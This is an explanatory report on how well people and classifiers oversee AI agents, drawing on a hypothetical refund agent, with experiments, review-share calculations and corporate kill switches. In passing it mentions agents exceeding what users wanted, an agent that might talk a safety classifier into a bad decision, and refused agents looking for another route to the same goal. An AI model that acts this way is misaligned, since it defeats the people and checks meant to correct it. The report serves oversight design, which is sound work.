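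The experiments scored different things, such as accuracy or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

In the pooled results, people working with AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) below whichever of the two was better alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performance by the combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better one's performances. The combination did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

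That average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same setup and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
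| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A reviewer can change the AI's accuracy by correcting its wrong answers and by overturning its right ones:

accuracy with review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy alone, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. For accuracy to rise from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds, reviewers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

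The retailer can expect more from its reviewers when they judge torn coats than when they add up the prices in an order. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and approving or refusing a refund is such a task. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could easily be due to chance.

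These experiments are old for this field, and most tested AI that classified or predicted things and couldn't write. The loss was also smaller in the later ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

### The same question for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI only. This time AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, which gave 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps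 with the earlier one, so these figures don't show that the loss has grown, but it persists with newer AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they warn that the automated agents may still have missed studies or misread designs. Results also varied widely between experiments. A pooled score treats every mistake alike, but a retailer might accept slightly lower accuracy on $40 shirts to avoid paying out $4,000 by mistake.

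Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings are correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

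### Reviewing what an agent has done

In most of these experiments, people received advice on a question. Someone who reviews an agent instead gets finished work and has to decide whether to look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had either a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, or a defect that made the checks fail.

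Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where participants looked, what they clicked, and physiological signals such as pulse. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some of those who missed a defect had run generic checks that couldn't expose it, or had produced the right evidence and misread it.

An AI refund agent might propose a $400 refund for a coat the customer never returned. The order exists, the amount matches the price, and the agent's summary is polite and complete. A reviewer could spend three minutes confirming all that and still approve the payment, because only the missing warehouse scan would reveal the error. The time she spent and the number of screens she opened therefore don't show whether she checked the right thing.

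More information about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, which lists the agent's steps along with summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checks would help a retailer with a queue of work to review, but reviewers who feel more confident without being more accurate could become less careful.

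The participants who missed the small errors had the agent's steps in front of them, which complicates the popular remedy of supervising agents while they run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for this remedy because people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. Supervising an agent while it runs does have a real advantage, since it would let people stop a payment before it leaves.

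### One dangerous command among many

The largest recent test of reviewers comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has since built "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic compared the two approaches.

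A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. Its totals imply these results:

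| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone, because the testers refused about 5 per cent of the 116 commands the classifier let through. Six is a small number, but the lower refusal rate suggests that people who review what a filter lets through may tend to miss the same cases the filter misses.

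Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when in the session the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, and tiredness would explain less of the drop.

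The testers worked in an artificial environment, where losing a database would not have harmed them, so people protecting their own systems would probably do better. But the command was clearly dangerous, and most mistakes are harder to see. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run without interruptions. It also doesn't report how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison covers only half of what a reviewer does.

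Anthropic's earlier post on the same feature, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false-alarm rate. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic says that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off with it, but few of the 1,053 testers reviewed that carefully.

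### How often users say yes

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, though its earlier post gave 93 per cent. Neither figure alone measures how well people review, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve without looking.

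Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. A rejected plan doesn't always contain an error, because the user may prefer another approach, but people who reject this many plans are evidently reading them. The equivalent for the retailer would be to have a manager review a proposed change in how the agent treats late returns, instead of approving each late return.

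Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. A company that counts its approval gates without checking how many staff have bypassed them will overestimate its oversight.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The experiment with the planted command is better evidence, because everyone faced the same kind of test.

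Approving fewer steps doesn't always mean paying less attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, another Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. The frequency of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they caught.

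### Why reviewers miss errors

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output without looking for enough other evidence. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust automation. Over-reliance is hard to notice in oneself. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

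A good agent makes this worse, because its errors are rare. Suppose the refund agent is right in 990 of every 1,000 cases it sends to a reviewer. If she catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones but also overturns 2 per cent of the right ones, she corrects 8 decisions and spoils about 20. In the formula above, review improves accuracy only if

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the reviewer improves on its accuracy only if she is more than about 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Approving everything would then give her a better score than careful but imperfect checking, and she would rarely see any harm from it. The calculation changes if a wrong approval costs much more than a wrong refusal, as with a $4,000 payment that the retailer can't recover.

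Reviewers also tend to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them, which is called approval fatigue. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Checking less after each correct output is reasonable until the agent meets a case it can't handle.

Time pressure has a similar effect, and people often know it. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. A retailer that pays reviewers per case closed puts them under that pressure.

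A reviewer who lacks information or authority can't correct a mistake, however closely she looks. The reviewer who agreed with the island customer but couldn't pay her also has little reason to read the next complaint carefully.

### Brandwine's case against repeated approvals

In a June 2026 interview with the news site The Register, Eric Brandwine attributed the decline to "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organisation take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. The Next Web reports his example of an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, responds to fewer after weeks of false ones, and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions follow the same pattern, doing a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

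According to Clubic, a French technology site, he said that people at Amazon still make the decisions, but that the company tries not to make them repeat the same decision over and over, which he considers unfair to them. Under what he calls "accountability end to end", an employee who deploys an agent remains responsible if a script the agent wrote causes an outage.

This is a practitioner's account, and Brandwine gave no measurements. His company also sells the automated alternative, the action policies in AgentCore. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits his description, but Anthropic sells an automated alternative too. The university study by Dissanayake and colleagues has no such commercial interest, and it supports part of his argument, that people miss plausible errors while feeling attentive. It also shows that people catch obvious errors, which Brandwine's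 account leaves out.

In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. AWS still recommends that customers require a person's approval before an agent's code reaches production.

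The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of approval. A senior engineer reviews a complete code change and knows the system it will affect, while someone who approves several commands a minute sees only fragments of the work. Brandwine's objection is strong against requiring approval for every $40 refund, but much weaker against referring a few sofa disputes a day to somebody who knows the product.

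### What helps reviewers

The decline over a session suggests sending reviewers fewer cases, and the bird and hotel results suggest sending them those they judge better than the agent does. Claude Code now works roughly this way. Its classifier handles routine actions, and requests go back to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for choosing which of an agent's cases go to a person.

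The retailer could also make silent errors visible. People respond well to a failed check, so the review screen should compare the proposed refund with the warehouse record and show "no return scanned" in red at the top if the warehouse has no record of the return. This is the cheapest improvement available, and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues indirectly supports it. However, it works only for errors that somebody has thought to check for, and it could make reviewers too trusting of cases without a red line.

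Reviewers can also make their own judgement before they see the AI's. The reviewer gets the customer's message, the photo and the order record, enters "refund" or "refuse", and only then sees what the agent proposed. Researchers call measures that make people think before accepting an answer "cognitive forcing functions". Dissanayake and colleagues list them among the proposed remedies for over-reliance, although their experiment varied the defects and not the way people reviewed them. The method takes longer, so the retailer might use it only for expensive or disputed claims.

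Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. The company worried that the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and in its tests the classifier did worse when it was given the explanations. A reviewer could likewise check the records, then read the agent's explanations.

A reviewer who refuses an agent's request should give a reason the agent can act on, such as "The parcel hasn't arrived, so wait for the scan." Brandwine says an agent told only that it lacks permission tends to look for another way to reach the same goal, and that results improve dramatically when it is told why the action would do harm. Refusing without a reason could therefore leave the reviewer with several new requests to check.

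Finally, the retailer can plant test errors, as Anthropic did. Once per shift, each reviewer would get an invented case with a known mistake, such as a refund for an order already refunded. The review software must recognise these cases and never pay them. If 20 reviewers each get one a day, the retailer will have 50 results within three working days. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors overall, the rate in a sample of 50 would usually fall between 69 and 91 per cent. A sample that size is enough to detect a drop to 14 per cent, but measuring each reviewer with the same precision would take about ten weeks.

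Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but it is less certain that they make reviewers more careful. They do raise the share of wrong cases that reviewers see. Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, though the researchers couldn't tell how long this lasts. The retailer should tell reviewers that test cases exist. If reviewers do badly one month, it should first check their workload and screens. If it disciplines people over the results, they may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, which would hurt customers with unusual but valid claims.

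## How much human review does a deployment need?

Once the retailer knows how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out how many cases to send them. In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI systems, published a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Companies that use it calculate how much review to do and then test that amount.

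### The cheapest policy that meets a target

Chatrath and colleagues begin by defining success. The company writes down what a correctly handled case looks like, which can include the steps the agent took. The retailer might count a refund as a success only if the right customer gets the right amount and the agent looked up the warehouse scan first.

Next, the company lists the review policies it would accept. One might be that a person checks every case where the agent is less than 80 per cent confident, and another might set the limit at 90 per cent. The agent then works through past cases whose correct outcome the company knows. From the results, the company estimates how reliable and how expensive each policy would be, and solves

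minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is a policy, C(π) is its average cost per case, including the reviewers' time, R(π) is the share of cases that end correctly after any review, and Y is the target for that share. The company chooses the cheapest policy that meets the target. If none does, it has to lower the target, improve the agent or the reviewers, or not deploy.

When the agent finishes each case before anyone decides whether to review it, reliability is

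R = (1 − r) × p + r × h

where *r* is the share of cases that go to a reviewer, *p* is the agent's accuracy on the rest, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. The company can try many thresholds on one set of results, because the threshold doesn't change what the agent did. If reviewers step in halfway through a case, the company has to run or simulate the agent again for each policy.

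Finally, the company freezes the chosen policy and tests it on cases it set aside. The policy that did best on the first cases may have been lucky, so its score there is too optimistic. The policy passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for its score on the new cases reaches the target. If it fails, the company can't adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

### Sixteen agents and 750 patient records

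Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems, each of which answered 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gave its confidence as a percentage. Answers with confidence below a threshold went to review. They used half the cases to set each system's threshold and the other half to test it.

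Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, but needed different amounts of review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of cases it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Review needed for a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Review needed for an 80% target | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| Review needed for a 76% target if reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90% | 68.8% | 41.6% |

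The first two rows come from the 375 cases used to set the thresholds, and the others from the 375 test cases. At the 76 per cent target, a hospital using GPT-5.4 would need about a third more review than one using Sonnet 5.

The difference comes mainly from how well the agents' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If an agent claimed 90 per cent confidence in every answer, reviewers couldn't use that figure to find the wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose, as long as it tends to be lower for wrong answers. When the agents called a case medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80 per cent, but they were right 34 per cent of the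 time.

Accuracy is a poor guide to this ability, as the two were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that newer ones were generally better at separating their successes from their failures on a customer-service benchmark, but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The retailer therefore has to measure this ability on refunds.

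A single reliability target can also make an agent look worse than it is. Two other systems in the hospital study, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. But Qwen needed human review of 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax. Agents tend to report the same few round confidence figures, which limits the available review thresholds. The lowest threshold at which Qwen met the target raised its reliability to 87 per cent, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence figures and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Comparing agents at several targets avoids most of this problem.

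Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that 90 per cent of reviewed cases would end correctly, which is generous given how people perform in experiments on reviewing AI. The reviewers also get the cases the agent was least sure of, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers lowered the assumption to 80 per cent, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to review to meet the 76 per cent target. The review shares in the table therefore depend on how accurate the reviewers are, and a hospital would have to test its own reviewers.

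### The refund agent's share

If the retailer reviews 30 per cent of refund requests, the agent gets 96 per cent of the rest right, and 90 per cent of reviewed cases end correctly, the reliability is

0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.942

or 94.2 per cent. At two minutes a case, reviewing 3,000 requests a day takes 100 hours. If the reviewers are right only 75 per cent of the time, reliability falls to 89.7 per cent, and the retailer still pays for the 100 hours.

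The next table adds other review shares. It assumes that the agent alone would get 90 per cent of all requests right and that reviewers see the agent's least confident cases first. All the figures are invented.

| Share reviewed | Agent's accuracy on the rest | Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | Reliability if reviewers are right 75% of the time | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
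| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.3% | 33 |
| 30% | 96.0% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 100 |
| 50% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 86.3% | 167 |
| 100% | – | 90.0% | 75.0% | 333 |

With the better reviewers, a 94 per cent target requires a review share of 30 per cent, while a 92.5 per cent target requires only 10 per cent, which saves 67 hours a day. With the weaker reviewers, no review share in the table reaches even 92 per cent, so the retailer should train them or fix their screens before hiring more.

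Past a certain point, more review makes the results worse, because reviewers take over cases that the agent handles better. The table exaggerates this effect because its figures are based on reviewers being equally good at easy and hard cases, and they would probably do better on the easy ones.

The retailer can also put a price on errors instead of setting a target. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula that adds the cost of people's decisions to a penalty for each error the agent makes without review. The retailer should apply the penalty to reviewers' errors too. At $30 an hour for reviewers and $20 per error, a 30 per cent review rate costs $14,600 a day and a 10 per cent rate costs $15,400. At $10 per error, the 10 per cent rate is cheaper, at $8,200 against $8,800. The right rate depends on what a wrong refund or refusal costs, and few companies have worked that out.

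To test the 30 per cent policy, the retailer could take 1,000 past requests that its experienced staff have decided. If the agent handled 700 alone and got 672 right, its accuracy would again be 96 per cent, but the lower end of the range would be about 94.6 per cent. The reliability estimate would be 94.2 per cent, with a lower end of about 93.2 per cent. Judged by that lower end, the policy would meet a 93 per cent target but not a 94 per cent one. This calculation still assumes that reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time. The retailer can measure their accuracy instead, for instance by giving them some of the same cases without the known answers.

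A pass applies only to the version of the agent tested. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a cloud provider's update to a model can change how an application behaves without the customer noticing. The retailer should rerun the test after every change to the model or the agent's instructions, and every few weeks in any case. If the retailer changes only the target or the reviewers' assumed accuracy, it can recalculate from the old results.

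### Tired reviewers

These calculations treat the reviewers' accuracy as fixed, but it probably falls as their workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult. In one version, the simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer saw every action.

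This follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan says that only a study with real people could show how fast they do. The automatic guard in the simulation was also weak, so the percentages mean little outside it. The simulation still shows that a company has to choose the review share and the number of staff together. Thirteen reviewers could get through the retailer's 3,000 cases in eight-hour shifts, but each would handle about 230 and have almost no time for a break. If they caught half as many errors in the last two hours as in the first two, the retailer should hire more people or review fewer cases.

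*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having automated checks read every action and pass selected cases to people. If people give every action equal review, their work grows with the number of actions, so each one gets less attention.

### Routing by harm and reversibility

An agent's confidence says nothing about what an error would cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that combines three conditions. The agent hands a case to a person if

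confidence < threshold, or the action is irreversible, or cost > spending limit

The second condition is a problem for the refund agent because the retailer can't easily get money back from a customer. If that makes refunds irreversible, a person has to review all of them. Official guidance raises the same problem. Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists making payments as an example. The retailer also needs to consider the size of the loss.

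Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if

chance of an error × loss × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

A two-minute review by someone paid $30 an hour costs $1. If 4 per cent of payments are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, a review breaks even on a $50 payment. Reviewing a $40 payment saves 80 cents on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing a $900 payment saves $18. This calculation leaves out the correct payments that reviewers block by mistake. It also underestimates the harm of wrongly refusing a payment, since a customer who doesn't get her $40 may never shop there again.

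*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five factors for deciding how far to automate an action: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can undo it, whether there is time for a review, whether something independent of the agent can check the result, and whether an attacker could influence the input. It ranks reversibility first, because an error that a company can undo only costs it money.

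*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent concerned must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A wrong note that the refund agent adds to an order can meet all three if only the agent has seen the note. A refund to the wrong customer fails the second and third, because she has received the money and the retailer needs her to send it back.

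Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes of reversibility and put any tool call that their software doesn't recognise in the strictest one. By default, the software asks for a person's approval for the strictest three. On recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times. At 1.6 approvals per request, the refund agent would need about 16,000 a day, more than if a person checked every refund once. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings were also unstable. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 matched the original classes.

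A delay can make a payment easier to stop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds "pausable" to the usual categories, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes review after the agent has acted but before the result becomes final. The retailer could have the agent approve refunds at once and release the money the next morning, which would give reviewers several hours to stop a suspicious batch. Most customers wouldn't mind, since bank transfers often take a day anyway.

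### Routing unfamiliar cases and random samples

An agent may be confident about a case unlike any it has handled before. If the retailer starts selling electric bicycles, the agent might apply its rules for coats to a customer whose battery is swelling. The retailer could have a person review every request about a product it has sold for less than 60 days, and every return request whose reason is rare in past cases. It should also look for changes in the agent's behaviour, such as a refusal rate that doubles overnight. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) reports that the Singaporean framework includes automated systems that flag anomalous agent behaviour.

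All these routes leave some cases unreviewed, and the retailer's claim of 96 per cent accuracy is about those cases. Reviewing a random sample is the only way to check that claim continuously. Checking 1 per cent of the 7,000 unreviewed cases each day, or 70 cases, would take less than two and a half hours. After ten days, the retailer would know the agent's accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. The sample should include refusals, and reviewers should decide each case before they see the agent's answer.

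Reviewing a sample protects few individual customers, because 99 per cent of the errors are outside it. But it can expose mistakes that the agent makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold never sends to a reviewer. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the retailer can write a new rule for it.

### Where the triggers come from

Software has to recognise these cases and pass them to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order: rules block forbidden actions, then approve low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The retailer would use its "request review" tool for the last step.

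One possible set of triggers for the retailer's 3,000 daily reviews appears below. Each case counts once, under the first trigger that applies. The filter's count comes from the earlier example, and the other volumes are invented.

| Trigger | What detects it | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above $500 | Action policy | 200 |
| Return above $100 that the warehouse has marked as damaged | Action policy, using warehouse records | 600 |
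| Threat, abuse or attempted trick | Content filter | 243 |
| New product or unusual reason | Comparison with past cases | 87 |
| Low confidence | Score on the agent's decision | 1,800 |
| Random sample | Review software | 70 |

If the retailer sends the 243 filtered messages to a person instead of blocking them, review takes about eight hours a day, and the 199 customers whose messages were harmless still get an answer. The 3,000 cases are then no longer only the ones the agent was least sure of, so the retailer has to measure the agent's accuracy on the other 7,000 again.

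An agent's own confidence score is a weak trigger for human review of deliberate fraud, because a customer who persuades the agent that her coat arrived torn has probably also raised its confidence. The retailer could have a separate model score the decision, or run each case twice and review those where the answers differ. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before, so a second run would expose some errors, but not those the agent repeats.

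A simple rule about the type of case may work as well as a score. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" answer to review, as well as the low-confidence ones. On average it needed slightly less review than confidence alone, 48.9 per cent of cases against 53 per cent, because the indeterminate answers were wrong much more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The retailer could use the same kind of rule for damaged coats.

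### Rare severe errors behind a good average

A reliability target counts all errors equally, whatever they cost. Suppose two versions of the retailer's system, including the reviewers, each handle 10,000 requests a day. Version A makes 580 errors that cost $40 each, so it is 94.2 per cent reliable. Version B makes 570 errors, so it is 94.3 per cent reliable, but 20 of them involve sofas and cost $900 each, while the rest cost $40. Version A's errors cost $23,200 a day and version B's cost $40,000, even though B is slightly more reliable.

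Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent could still have an excellent average. They found that newer models broke fewer rules on the customer-service benchmark and most violations were minor. But wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

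READY lets a company add a limit on severe losses. One measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 per cent. With version A, the worst 100 requests of the day lose $40 each. With version B, the worst 100 include the 20 sofas and lose $212 on average, so a limit of $100 would rule it out. The hospital study didn't use this option and counted every wrong answer equally, whether or not it could have harmed a patient.

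Such a limit requires far more test cases than an average does. In a test with 375 cases, the worst 1 per cent is about four cases, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting "insufficient evidence" when there are too few. If the retailer finds no severe errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30 severe errors a day. With 70 random checks a day, the retailer would take about five months on average to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

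The retailer therefore can't rely on reviewing a tested share of cases to prevent severe errors. It still needs the payment cap, the automatic stop and the limits on data access, which work the same way however often the agent fails. Reviewers can then concentrate on errors that are common enough to measure.

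## What has happened in organisations that run these controls?

Bradesco, a large Brazilian bank, decides how strictly to control an AI project before the project starts. Its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a classification tree that asks whether a proposed use involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. According to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has two possible answers, the bank can set controls for all eight combinations in advance instead of debating each project separately.

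The refund agent is as hard to classify here as on CoSAI's scale of autonomy, so the retailer would have to treat small and large refunds as two uses or put the whole agent in the stricter class. The three questions also don't cover how much money is at stake or whether anyone can undo the action.

Bradesco says it uses generative AI in human resources, legal work, customer service and its ombudsman's office. Almost everything in those departments involves personal data, so a project's class probably depends mostly on the other two questions. Neither account gives the number of projects in the strictest class or mentions any that the bank turned down.

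### Delta's gateway switch

Brittany Doncaster, Delta Air Lines' chief architect, told AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026 that the airline decides how to stop an AI agent before starting it. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Delta's agents currently work under human supervision and that the airline built its own switch at the gateway, which can block traffic to an agent within seconds.

According to HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the same talk, every agent has to pass a common set of safety and quality tests before release. After release, Delta keeps scoring whether the agent answers correctly and uses suitable tools. Staff get a warning if the score falls below one threshold, and the switch cuts the agent off if it falls below a second, lower one. Delta can cut off one agent or all of them, and can replay a whole run to find out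 what went wrong. Each action carries the identity of the person who asked for it.

"Within seconds" covers only the time from the bad score to the cut-off. Suppose the retailer scored one refund decision in 100, and cut the agent off when fewer than 45 of the last 50 scored decisions were right. At the agent's usual accuracy of 96 per cent, 48 would be right. If a fault then made every decision wrong, it would take about four more scored decisions to trigger the cut-off, which means about 400 requests, or nearly an hour. A fault that affected only the island customers would probably never trigger it. Delta may score far more than one decision in 100, but any switch of this kind can act only after enough bad decisions have been scored.

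Delta also helped AWS develop Greenlight, and Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Delta plans to use the service to make sure every rebooking follows its policies. Delta's *Responsible Approach to AI* says the board's audit committee oversees AI strategy. On paper, this is one of the more complete arrangements any company has described publicly. But Doncaster was speaking at a supplier's conference, and neither account of her talk mentions the switch having to cut off a live agent.

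### Reviews that take longer than the work

For *Reimagine 2026*, AWS held confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries over nine months. Help Net Security reports that some of the organisations still applied review processes designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and *Reimagine 2026* concludes that the policy is "pushing it underground".

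A team that avoids the review usually avoids the controls attached to it too. Its agent doesn't appear in the inventory, its model calls may not pass through the central filter, and nobody has named a reviewer. One executive told AWS that "shadow AI", AI that staff use without the company's knowledge, is ten times as big as the older problem of unapproved software. Chris Sedore, the chief information officer of Boston University, estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of people there use AI at least weekly, some of it "going rogue".

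The multiple of ten is best read as an impression, because the executives were estimating something that by definition they can't see. AWS also has a stake in the diagnosis. Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* reports that Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice-president for agentic AI, said many agents get stuck in security reviews because nobody can guarantee that they will obey all the rules, and that Greenlight should solve this problem. Some of those agents should have been held back. For example, a three-month delay to the refund agent would have been justified if it couldn't keep to the returns policy.

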